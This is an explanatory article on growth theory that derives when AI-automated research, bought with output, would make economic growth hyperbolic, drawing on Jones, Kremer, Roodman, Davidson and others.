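# Buying AI researchers with output: when reinvestment makes economic growth hyperbolic

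## Why growth in standard models depends on the number of researchers

Growth theory studies why output per person rises over time and what determines how fast. In its current models, lasting growth comes from new ideas, meaning any knowledge that gets more out of the same materials and hours of work, and new ideas come from research. Researchers are people, and in these models the long-run growth rate depends on how fast their number grows. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that could do research would loosen that restriction, because an economy can turn its output into more computers but not into more people. Under some conditions growth would then become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate would rise with output so quickly that output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether those conditions hold depends on a handful of quantities, most of which already appear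 in the models of human research.

Those models have to fit a long record of steady growth. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 1.8% a year since 1870. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) notes that a trend line through the years 1870 to 1929, extended forward, comes close to the actual level many decades later. Charles I. Jones, the Stanford economist who wrote that survey, gave the standard model its present form in the 1990s.

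### Ideas and increasing returns

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Cars, barrels of oil and hours of a surgeon's time are all rival. Ideas are non-rival. Thomas Jefferson wrote in a letter of 1813 that "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth, has a favourite example in oral rehydration therapy. This solution of salts and a little sugar in water saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, points out that the recipe does not become scarcer as more parents use it, although the salts do.

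Only the instructions for making a product are non-rival. A chemist who has mastered a difficult recipe is a rival input, since she can work in only one laboratory at a time, and so is a printed copy of a blueprint. The instructions can be very expensive to discover, and the product expensive to make, but the instructions are still non-rival because their discovery only has to be paid for once.

Economists derive increasing returns to scale from this using the replication argument. A firm can double its production of computer chips by building a second, identical factory and staffing it with equally skilled workers. It does not have to invent the chip again, because both factories can use the same design. Doubling the rival inputs alone therefore doubles output. If the firm also improves its designs, output more than doubles.

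A common way to write this for a whole economy is

Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A the stock of knowledge, K capital (machines and buildings) and L labour. The exponents are elasticities: a 1% rise in K raises output by α%, and a 1% rise in A raises it by σ%. The exponents on capital and labour add up to 1, so doubling both doubles output, whatever α is. Doubling A as well multiplies output by a further 2^σ. If σ is 1, the economy produces four times as much with twice the people and machines.

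One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code of the first spreadsheet program made any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on capital *per person* and on the *total* stock of ideas. Robert Solow showed in 1956 that accumulating capital cannot sustain growth by itself, because each additional machine per worker adds less than the last. Growth in the stock of ideas does not face that limit, so sustained growth depends on what makes the stock grow.

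### The idea production function

The models answer with an equation for new knowledge, the idea production function:

dA/dt = b · R^λ · A^φ

The left side is the amount of new knowledge that research adds to the stock A each year. R is research effort, which in the standard models means the number of researchers. The constant b sets the units, and the two exponents express the economic assumptions.

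The exponent λ, the research elasticity, measures how much the flow of new ideas at a given moment rises with the number of researchers. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the flow. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, though, which pushes λ below 1. With λ = 0.75, doubling their number multiplies the flow by 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

The exponent φ, the returns to the knowledge stock, measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Earlier knowledge supplies tools and theories, which raises φ. Jones calls this the standing-on-shoulders effect. But people may also find the easiest ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find and lowers φ. At φ = 0 the two effects cancel. At φ = −0.5, doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies the flow of new knowledge by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so the same researchers find 29% less per year.

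With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls whenever φ is below 1, even if φ is positive. If φ = 0.5, for example, doubling the stock of knowledge raises the flow of ideas by 41%, but the flow would have to double to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

### The balanced growth rate

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, worked out what this implies for an economy in which the number of researchers rises steadily. Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

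(dA/dt)/A = b · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Economists look for a path of balanced growth, on which every quantity grows at a constant percentage rate. The left side is constant only if the numerator and the denominator on the right grow equally fast. When the number of researchers grows at rate n, the numerator R^λ grows at λn. When knowledge grows at rate g, the denominator A^(1−φ) grows at (1−φ)g. Setting λn = (1−φ)g yields

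g = λn / (1−φ)

The economy also moves toward this rate from other starting points. If knowledge grows faster than g, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows. The reverse happens if knowledge grows more slowly than g. With λ = 0.75, φ = −0.5 and researchers growing at 2% a year, knowledge grows at 1% a year. The ratio λ/(1−φ), here 0.5, is the returns to research, r. In the long run, 1% more research effort means r% more knowledge. Output per person grows at σ times the rate of knowledge in the simplest version, which has no capital, and somewhat faster when capital also accumulates. Either way, its growth rate is a fixed multiple of n.

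In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population they come from, since their share of it cannot exceed 100%. Long-run growth in income per person is then proportional to population growth, n. This is called semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from deliberate research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on n, which is set outside the model. William Nordhaus, who reached a version of this result in 1969, called it "peculiar". It seems less odd when n is the growth rate of the worldwide research community rather than of one country's population. Ideas cross borders, so Luxembourg benefits from German research and need not grow slowly because it has few people.

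In this model, permanently raising the share of workers in research raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose a government raises that share from 1% to 2%. With the numbers above, the flow of ideas immediately jumps by 68%, and the growth rate of knowledge rises from 1% to about 1.7% a year. But as knowledge accumulates faster, each further discovery gets harder, and the growth rate drifts back toward 1%. The policy doubles R only once, while sustaining g requires R to keep growing. The level of knowledge still ends up 2^r, or 1.41, times as high as it would otherwise have been, and output per person ends up about 40% higher after accounting for the workers who left the production of goods.

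Growth drifts back slowly, and in this example half of the extra growth remains after 31 years. A long series of such changes can therefore produce growth that looks permanent, which is how Jones (2022) interprets the recent US record in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. By his accounting, rising education, a better allocation of resources and a rising research share held US growth substantially above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. None of these can continue forever. Jones (2023) makes the same point in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers, and identifies growth in the worldwide number of people searching for ideas as the lasting source of economic growth.

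### Why φ is below 1

All of this requires φ to be less than 1, which was not the case in the first modern models. Romer's 1990 model in effect had φ = 1. The terms in A then cancel, and the growth rate of knowledge is b · R^λ. A constant number of researchers therefore produces constant exponential growth, and a larger research budget raises the growth rate permanently.

But the number of researchers has not been constant. In France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States together, the number of scientists and engineers in research rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. With φ = 1 and λ = 0.75, that should have multiplied the growth rate almost fivefold. Instead, US growth per person fell from an average of 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970. Jones (1995) raised the same objection to a wider class of models in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous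 Growth Models*. In these models, a permanent change in some policy variable permanently changes growth. US growth rates show no large lasting changes, so if these models are right, either such variables have had no large lasting changes or their changes have cancelled out.

The evidence against φ = 1 is strong, and direct measurements of falling research productivity add to it, but it does not establish the exact value of φ. Jones grants that a value of 0.95 could be consistent with the comparison. He also concedes that there is no obvious reason φ must stay constant. Ideas could be easy to find for a while and then hard, like diamonds in a mine with rich and poor veins.

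*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models that keep φ = 1 and explain the same record of steady growth differently. In some, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence, so λ is in effect close to zero. In others, faster innovation shortens the time for which each inventor can profit from an invention, which discourages investment in research. These accounts are hard to distinguish from Jones's in aggregate data, because the ratio of λ to 1−φ can be the same whether both are large or both are close to zero. Automating research would relieve a shortage of researchers, but if growth is held back by sequential experiments or short-lived profits, even a great many more researchers could leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. The semi-endogenous model is the usual starting point for the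 economics of AI research, and the derivations that follow use it, with φ below 1.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth of any quantity x that feeds back on itself can be sorted with one equation:

dx/dt = c · x^(1+ε)

Dividing by x shows that the growth rate is c · x^ε. If ε = 0, the growth rate is c at every level of x, and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as x rises. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with x, and growth is hyperbolic.

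The solution takes two steps. Moving all the terms in x to one side gives x^(−1−ε) dx = c dt. Integrating from the starting value x₀ at time 0 then gives, for any ε other than zero,

x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − ε·c·t)^(−1/ε)

For positive ε, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(ε · c · x₀^ε). There x is infinite. Since c · x₀^ε is just the growth rate at the start, g₀, the formula becomes

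t* = 1 / (ε · g₀)

The date when output becomes infinite depends only on the strength of the feedback and the initial growth rate. The table shows the growth of three economies, as multiples of their initial size, when all three start at the same size and with the same growth rate of 2% a year.

| Years from start | ε = 0 (exponential) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
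| 40 | 2.23 | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 3.84 | 50.0 |
| Infinite value | never | year 100 | year 50 |

With ε = 1, every doubling of x doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many fit into 50 years. No real economy can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy by year 50, because some input it leaves out will have run short.

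Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, solve the same equation and distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the right-hand columns of the table. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Romer's case of φ = 1 is Type I when the number of researchers grows. With λ = 0.75 and n = 2%, for example, the growth rate of knowledge doubles every 46 years.

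### Increasing returns without an explosion

With a fixed number of researchers, the idea production function is itself an equation of this form. Knowledge feeds back on its own growth with exponent φ, so 1+ε = φ, and ε is negative whenever φ is below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to the algorithms behind AI. With outside inputs constant, growth slows toward zero if the elasticity of new ideas to existing ideas is below 1, and acceleration sustains itself only if that elasticity is above 1. In the running example, if the number of researchers stopped growing, the 1% growth rate of knowledge would halve in 67 years and keep falling. Growth in the standard model is exponential because a growing population keeps offsetting this slowdown.

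Growth in standard models does not keep accelerating, which is puzzling because the economy as a whole already has increasing returns. With twice the people, machines and knowledge, it produces more than twice as much. More output could pay for more inputs, which would raise output more than proportionally, so one might expect the growth rate to keep rising.

The loop does not close because output cannot supply all the inputs. A society that doubles its output can double its factories within some years by investing the proceeds, but as Trammell and Korinek point out, capital accumulates with output and labour does not. In the standard model, the population grows at its own rate n, however rich the economy becomes. Better ideas raise every researcher's income but not the number of researchers. Economists call an input accumulable when its stock grows as more output goes into it. In the full-automation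 model of Aghion and colleagues, increasing returns become explosive once they apply to accumulable inputs alone. The standard model does not meet that condition because its research depends on people.

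## What it means for output to buy researchers

Firms and governments spend more on research as economies grow, and much of the money pays salaries, so output already buys researchers in the everyday sense. Growth theory uses a stricter sense, because a richer economy may get more research or may only pay more for the same amount.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), states exactly when an input X is accumulable: dX/dt, the yearly change in its stock, must be an increasing function of output Y. Machines are the standard example:

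dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

Here s is the share of output that the economy invests, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. If output Y stays constant, the stock of machines K settles at sY/δ, where investment replaces the machines that wear out. An economy with twice the output therefore ends up with twice the machines.

Davidson's definition concerns whether more output increases an input at a given moment. Some inputs rise with output for a while and then stop, so they cannot sustain a feedback loop. Growth can keep accelerating only if research effort continues to rise with output, however large output becomes.

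### Which research inputs keep up with output

Higher research wages look like the most direct way to buy researchers. Suppose a country spends a fixed share s of its output on them, and that workers earn labour's share of output, so the wage is (1−α)Y/L. The number of researchers it can afford is the budget divided by the wage:

sY / [(1−α)Y/L] = s·L/(1−α)

If research gets a fixed share of output, higher output per person doesn't let it hire a larger share of the workforce, because wages rise in proportion. Suppose labour earns two thirds of output and research gets 2%. The research budget can then hire 3% of the workforce at the average wage. After a tenfold rise in output per person, it can still hire 3%, at ten times the salary. A single country can hire more researchers by outbidding others for foreign scientists, but the world as a whole cannot.

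Spending a larger *share* of output on research does add researchers by drawing them from other work, but only until everyone does research. Going from 1% to 100% of workers, which would leave nobody to produce food, would multiply research effort by 100, or between six and seven doublings. With returns to research r of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the stock of knowledge would be ten times as large as otherwise.

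Longer schooling can make each researcher more productive, and richer societies can afford more of it, but it uses up the student's own years. Suppose every additional year of study raised a researcher's productivity by 10%, with no diminishing returns. Ten more years would then multiply productivity by 2.6. But once a person had fewer than about ten working years left after graduation, another year of study would reduce their total research, because the gain in skill wouldn't make up for the lost year. More output can't remove this limit unless it also lengthens people's lives.

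Laboratory equipment is accumulable in the full sense. A richer economy can keep adding microscopes and computers, but people still have to use them. One way to write research effort with both inputs is

R = E^f · S^(1−f)

where E is equipment, S the number of scientists, and f the accumulable share of research. If the number of scientists is fixed and equipment grows in proportion to output, research effort grows as Y^f. With f = 0.4, a tenfold rise in output raises research effort 2.5-fold. The effect never stops, but research falls further and further behind output. This formula also assumes that equipment can always replace some of the scientists' work. If it cannot, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the number of people.

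An AI system that does everything a researcher does would make f equal to 1. The program is non-rival, so once it exists, adding another AI researcher takes only the compute to run it. An economy that doubles its computing hardware doubles the number of AI researchers it can run, and it can do so again after the next doubling of output. Of the five cases, only this one lets research effort grow as fast as output indefinitely, provided the economy can also supply the energy and materials for the hardware.

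The same chips can count as researchers or as laboratory equipment. If they help a chemist analyse results that only she can interpret, they are equipment, and her time still limits the work.

### Paying from current output or building a stock

Economists had written models in which output pays for research long before anyone applied them to AI. Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer did so in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991), which examines how trade between similar countries affects their growth. In one version of their model, research requires skilled people and existing knowledge. In the other, the "lab equipment" model, research uses the same mix of labour and machines as the production of ordinary goods. Society obtains new designs by giving up some of those goods, so research effort is simply a share of output. In the notation of the idea production function:

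dA/dt = b · (sY)^λ · A^φ

Rivera-Batiz and Romer in effect set λ = 1 and φ = 0, so a given amount of output always yields the same number of new designs. In their model, output is proportional to the number of designs once capital has adjusted. The flow of new designs is then proportional to the existing stock, and growth is exponential even with a constant population. Exponential growth depends on output being exactly proportional to the number of designs. If output rose slightly more than proportionally, growth would be hyperbolic.

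The lab equipment model still includes labour. Part of the research budget pays for scientists' work, just as part of the price of a car pays for assembly workers' work. The model assumes that better technology raises the productivity of both groups at the same rate. This assumption fails if an experiment always takes one chemist one month. Her salary rises with output per person, so a budget that grows at the same rate pays for no more experiments. The model therefore describes human research well only if machines and new methods raise researchers' productivity as fast as everyone else's. It fits fully automated research more naturally.

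When output buys researchers, better technology raises the research budget by raising output, so knowledge affects discovery through the budget as well as through φ. If population and capital are constant, the total exponent on A is σλ + φ. An economist who estimated that total and mistook it for φ would overstate how much old ideas directly help researchers find new ones.

AI researchers would run on hardware that an economy accumulates over years, so their number depends on past investment as well as on current output. With C for the stock of compute and p for its price in units of output,

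dC/dt = (s/p)·Y − δ·C

Suppose output has been constant for years, chips lose 20% of their capacity a year, and output suddenly doubles. In the lab equipment model, research effort doubles at once. If research effort depends on a stock of compute instead, it takes three and a half years to make half of that increase. When output grows steadily at rate g, the stock equals (s/p)·Y/(g+δ). At 2% growth, the economy holds about 4.5 times its current yearly purchases of compute. At 20% growth, it holds only 2.5 times, because output was much smaller in earlier years.

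This lag slows the acceleration but does not change the threshold at which growth becomes hyperbolic. An individual laboratory may never notice the lag because it can quickly rent more chips, but that leaves fewer for everyone else until manufacturers build more.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same kind of stock equation for AI workers in general, in a model with no technological progress. The stock of workers grows by the amount invested in them divided by the cost of hardware that does one person's work. They put that cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. On these assumptions, saving 20% of output is enough for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year.

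That growth would be very fast but exponential. Twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much output, and reinvesting it doubles them again in the same amount of time. Acceleration also requires new ideas. The 30% figure depends heavily on the brain estimate and on the assumption that AI software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. If an AI worker cost $150,000 instead, the economy would have to invest its entire output to reach 30% under the same formula.

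### When output produced people

In pre-industrial economies, higher output created more potential researchers, because better harvests let more children survive. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when income is below it. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined this assumption with the non-rivalry of ideas.

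The derivation starts from production with labour L and a fixed amount of land. If x is land's share in production and we set the amount of land to 1,

Y = A^σ · L^(1−x)

Income per person is Y/L, or A^σ/L^x. More people on the same land means less income for each. If population always adjusts until income is back at subsistence, L^x must grow in proportion to A^σ, and therefore

L ∝ A^(σ/x)

Kremer considers one third a generous value for x, because landlords in sharecropping usually took less than half of the crop and even very poor economies did some work other than farming. With x = 1/3 and σ = 1, doubling knowledge eventually supports eight times as many people at the same standard of living.

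If a constant fraction of people have new ideas, research effort R is proportional to population. Putting A^(σ/x) in place of R in the idea production function gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(σλ/x + φ)

Growth is hyperbolic when this exponent is greater than 1. With λ = 0.75 and φ = −0.5, the values used earlier, the exponent is 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75. With a fixed population, the exponent was φ alone, or −0.5. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, but in the Malthusian economy each improvement also lets the economy support more people to look for the next one.

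Rearranging the condition gives σ·r > x. When σ is 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed land's share in production, x. Here r is 0.5 and x is 1/3, so the loop accelerates even though the amount of land is fixed.

### Kremer's evidence

In Kremer's simplest version, λ and φ are both 1, and the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. He tested this against estimates of world population for the past million years. The estimates for dates before 10,000 BC come from Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 mainly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the later ones from the United Nations. The table shows a selection. Each growth rate covers the period from the date shown to the next date in Kremer's full list.

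| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across all 37 periods, each additional billion people goes with about half a percentage point more growth per year. A straight line through the data passes close to the origin, as the model predicts. Most of that fit comes from recent centuries, because the periods before 1500 all had few people and very little growth. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changed, but the share of the variation explained by population fell from 92% to 62%.

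Growth can be hyperbolic even if the growth rate of population isn't proportional to its level. In the general version of the model, with σ = 1, the growth rate of population is proportional to L raised to the power λ − x(1−φ), and any positive exponent gives an infinite population at a finite date. Kremer's estimates of this exponent range from 0.9 to 1.4, though he warns that they are imprecise.

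The running example, with λ = 0.75 and φ = −0.5, gives an exponent of only 0.25, so it implies much less acceleration. Kremer calculated that φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 would fit both the ancient record and modern productivity growth of 2% a year. A λ above 1 would mean that additional inventors help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, perhaps through specialisation and denser contact in cities. Alternatively, something besides the number of people, such as better institutions, may have contributed to the acceleration.

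Population growth could also have accelerated because existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to discover, whatever the size of the population. Kremer calculates that φ would have to be about 4 for this to explain the acceleration. Doubling knowledge would then multiply its growth rate by eight, but technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

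He also compared regions that had different populations and could not copy one another's inventions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them, and they stayed almost entirely separate until about 1500. Kremer assumes that the regions began with similar technology and population density, so larger regions started with more people.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
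|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The level of technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians, according to Kremer's source, lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

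Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. As Davidson points out, Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could by itself explain why farming began in one and not the other. When calibrated to the Old World, the model also predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. The comparison supports the idea that larger populations discover more, but it provides little evidence about the size of λ or φ.

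### How the demographic transition broke the loop

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to population data. The curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they probably meant as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

Kremer uses his own model to explain why the acceleration ended. Population does not adjust instantly to better technology because people can only have children so quickly. When x = 1/3 and σ = 1, population must grow three times as fast as knowledge to hold income at subsistence. Population can grow by at most about 2% a year, so income per person starts to rise once knowledge grows by more than 0.7% a year. Beyond some level of income, parents have fewer children as they get richer. This may be because, for example, they choose to invest more in each child's education or lose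 more in wages when they take time to raise children.

The acceleration thus produced the incomes that ended it. From then on the semi-endogenous model applies, because population growth no longer rises with output.

Davidson dates the break to around 1880, when fertility began to fall in developed countries despite rising incomes. More output then led to richer people instead of more people, so it no longer increased the number of potential researchers. It still increased capital and knowledge, but in his reading these were not enough to sustain acceleration, and the growth rate at the technological frontier stopped rising.

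Davidson thinks it less likely that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. In several models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, even with the steeply diminishing returns to research that economists observe. In the same models, the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if those returns had diminished much less steeply. This evidence comes from models, not a separate measurement, and he remains uncertain about the cause.

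If he is right, AI could restore the feedback that the transition removed. Davidson imagines robots that can do any job a person does, at lower cost. Total labour is then people plus robots, and the stock of robots grows through investment, like other capital. Ideas raise output, output pays for more robots, and the robots find more ideas. In 2021 Davidson estimated a more than 10% chance that world output would grow by over 30% a year at some point before 2100. This combined a better than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a better than one in three chance that it then has this effect.

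The new loop could run much faster than the old one. World population has never doubled in less than about 33 years, while the stock of computing hardware can grow as fast as investment and manufacturing allow. But an additional AI system adds only what its software can do, whereas every additional person in 1500 had the full range of human abilities. If research still needs people for some tasks, more output does not supply those people.

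### Doubts about the early record

The economist David Roodman (2020), writing for Open Philanthropy, fitted a statistical model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, that also affect later growth. He estimates that the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.55 power of output, so ε in the earlier feedback equation is about 0.55. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Assuming the same process continues, output would stay finite in only one simulated path in 10^69.

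The recent data suggest that hyperbolic growth has not continued. Leaving out random shocks, the formula t* = 1/(ε·g₀) predicts infinite output 28 years after 2019 only if output was already growing by about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman found the same discrepancy when he fitted his model to the data before each date and compared its forecast with what followed. Every value since 1990 was lower than the model predicted. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, by contrast, was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than a smooth feedback loop with random shocks would normally produce.

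The early population data are the weakest part of the evidence. McEvedy and Jones admitted to some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They put world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while Deevey's figure is 86.5 million. Deevey's estimates also give a different history, in which growth averaged 0.07% a year between 8000 and 4000 BC, when farming was spreading, and then only 0.01% a year for the next four thousand years.

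Estimates of early output are not an independent check on this, because they come largely from the population figures. Roodman's starting value for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Hanson (2000), an earlier study of long-run output, used a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from the same population estimates that Kremer used.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, rejects the claim that growth was roughly proportional to the size of the economy for most of history. He argues that Kremer's regressions show little except that population growth has increased, which nobody disputed. Growth may instead have jumped a few times, with the spread of farming and with industry, and followed no simple pattern in between. Radiocarbon studies he collected suggest that the adoption of farming brought distinct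 accelerations in separate regions.

In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that the data are very poor and that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He thought the criticism of the regressions went too far, since Kremer had checked whether his model's errors were independent, as they should be if the model is right. He also pointed out that exact proportionality is the wrong thing to test, because it corresponds to ε = 1, while any value above zero leads to infinity if the process continues.

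A future acceleration is also possible under Garfinkel's episodic account. Hanson describes history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and expects that another could begin within the next century. But we can learn little from two or three jumps about what causes one, and they would not show that growth accelerates when output can produce more researchers.

The analogy with AI depends more on what caused early growth than on the shape of the curve. Davidson reports that Garfinkel also doubts whether new ideas were the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution. If they were not, the pre-industrial economy was not a test of the loop, and its history is weak evidence either way. But if ideas did drive growth, population did respond to output, and growth still failed to accelerate for thousands of years, then the returns to research must have been too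 low to overcome the scarcity of land. That would be a reason to doubt that the AI version will accelerate, unless research has higher returns today.

Davidson thinks the feedback loop probably played an important role in early growth, alongside structural changes around the industrial revolution. The blog Cold Takes had used the same loop to argue for AI's importance, but its post *A note on historical economic growth* describes the data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit. History therefore gives the mechanism some support but cannot settle whether it would work with AI. Erdil and Besiroglu find the argument for explosive growth persuasive even if this account of economic history is wrong, because it also follows from standard models once labour can be accumulated. Whether growth becomes explosive would then depend on the values of λ, φ and the other parameters in a modern economy.

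## The inequality that decides whether growth becomes hyperbolic

In the third worked example of their chapter, Aghion and colleagues put all of these parameters into one model and find the combination that decides whether growth explodes. The economy has a fixed number of people. It invests a share s of its output in capital K, of which a fraction δ wears out each year:

dK/dt = s · A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α) − δ·K

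Research uses some of the same capital together with a fixed number S of scientists. Research effort is R = K^f · S^(1−f), so the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = b · S^((1−f)λ) · K^(fλ) · A^φ

K stands for everything that output can buy, including lathes and the computers that run AI researchers, while L and S stand for the inputs it cannot buy. Putting a fixed fraction of capital into research and the rest into factories changes the constants but not the exponents.

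One can read α and f as degrees of automation. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, making a product involves many tasks, each done either by people or by machines. If all tasks matter equally, the exponent on capital is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Aghion and colleagues apply this to research as well as to goods. Their exponent on capital in research, β, corresponds to fλ here, so it is only λ even when research is fully automated.

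### One trip round the loop

Let g_K and g_A be the growth rates of capital and knowledge. Leaving out depreciation for the moment, we get them by dividing the first equation by K and the second by A:

g_K = s · L^(1−α) · A^σ / K^(1−α)

g_A = b · S^((1−f)λ) · K^(fλ) / A^(1−φ)

More knowledge raises the growth rate of capital, and more capital lowers it. The opposite holds for the growth rate of knowledge. To see how the two rates change over time, note that A^σ grows at σ times the rate of A, and that dividing by K^(1−α) subtracts (1−α) times the rate of K. Therefore

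dg_A/dt = g_A · [fλ·g_K − (1−φ)·g_A]

dg_K/dt = g_K · [σ·g_A − (1−α)·g_K]

Suppose that knowledge grows at a constant rate. The second bracket then pushes g_K toward σ/(1−α) times g_A. If capital instead grows at a constant rate, the first bracket pushes g_A toward fλ/(1−φ) times g_K. Going round the loop once, from knowledge to capital and back to knowledge, multiplies the growth rate by the product of these two factors:

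γ = σfλ / ((1−α)(1−φ))

Growth is hyperbolic when γ is greater than 1. Jones (2026) revisits this model in the note *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* and calls γ the "loop gain", by analogy with an amplifier whose output feeds back into its input.

Suppose research is fully automated (f = 1), with λ = 0.75 and φ = −0.5 as before, and σ = 1. If α is 1/3, knowledge growth of 1% a year leads to capital growth of 1.5%, which supports knowledge growth of only 0.75%. The next round reduces it to 0.56%, and growth dies away. If machines do more of the work in production and α is 0.6, knowledge growth of 1% leads to capital growth of 2.5%, which supports knowledge growth of 1.25%. The next round raises it to 1.56%. Research is equally difficult in both economies, but the second accelerates because the same knowledge growth leads to more capital growth.

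In reality both rates change at once rather than in successive trips, but the multiplier still gives the right threshold. At γ = 1, the two growth rates can stay constant with a fixed population, which gives exponential growth. When γ is below 1, they fall toward zero unless the population grows.

If the numbers of workers and scientists both grow at rate n, an economy with γ below 1 has a balanced growth path. Adding this growth to the two equations and solving them gives

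g_A = r·n / (1−γ)

Without purchased research, γ is zero and knowledge grows at the semi-endogenous rate r·n. Buying research multiplies that rate by 1/(1−γ). In the example with α = 1/3, γ is 0.75 and the multiplier is 4, so population growth of 1% a year would produce knowledge growth of 2% instead of 0.5%. Trammell and Korinek derive the same kind of multiplier for an economy that automates research but not production. The multiplier grows without bound as γ approaches 1, because each trip around the feedback loop then preserves nearly all of the previous trip's effect.

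Eicher and Turnovsky (1999), in *Non-scale Models of Economic Growth*, had already used a general growth model to ask when balanced growth does not depend on the size of the economy. The path described above has this property because its growth rate depends on the population's growth rate, not its size. Past the threshold, no such path exists, and growth accelerates even with a constant population.

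### The same condition as a sum

The inequality γ > 1 is easier to interpret after some rearranging. As long as α is below 1, multiplying both sides by 1−α leaves the direction of the inequality unchanged:

σfλ/(1−φ) > 1−α

The ratio λ/(1−φ) is the returns to research, r, so this is the same as

α + σ·f·r > 1

This is the combined-returns inequality. If the economy has 1% more of everything that output can buy, output rises by α% directly. Research effort also rises by f%, which in the long run raises knowledge by f·r% and output by a further σ·f·r%. If the two effects on output add up to more than 1%, the economy has increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate. In the example above, the sum is 0.83 when α is 1/3 and 1.1 when α is 0.6.

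Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the additive form, which they write as λ/φ + β > 1, for the case in which AI does all research and σ is 1. Their φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, so it corresponds to 1−φ here, and their β corresponds to α. If doubling every machine and every AI worker doubles output, α is 1 and any positive returns to research are enough to make growth hyperbolic. Growth can still be hyperbolic when α is below 1. If a shortage of land or of some human skill lowers α to 0.9, for example, r only has to be above 0.1.

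They begin with a more general result about increasing returns. Suppose that output can buy every input and that multiplying all inputs by x multiplies output by x^d. The economy invests in such a way that all inputs grow at the same rate. The growth of inputs is then proportional to Y divided by the quantity of inputs, and the quantity of inputs is proportional to Y^(1/d). It follows that

dY/dt ∝ Y^(2−1/d)

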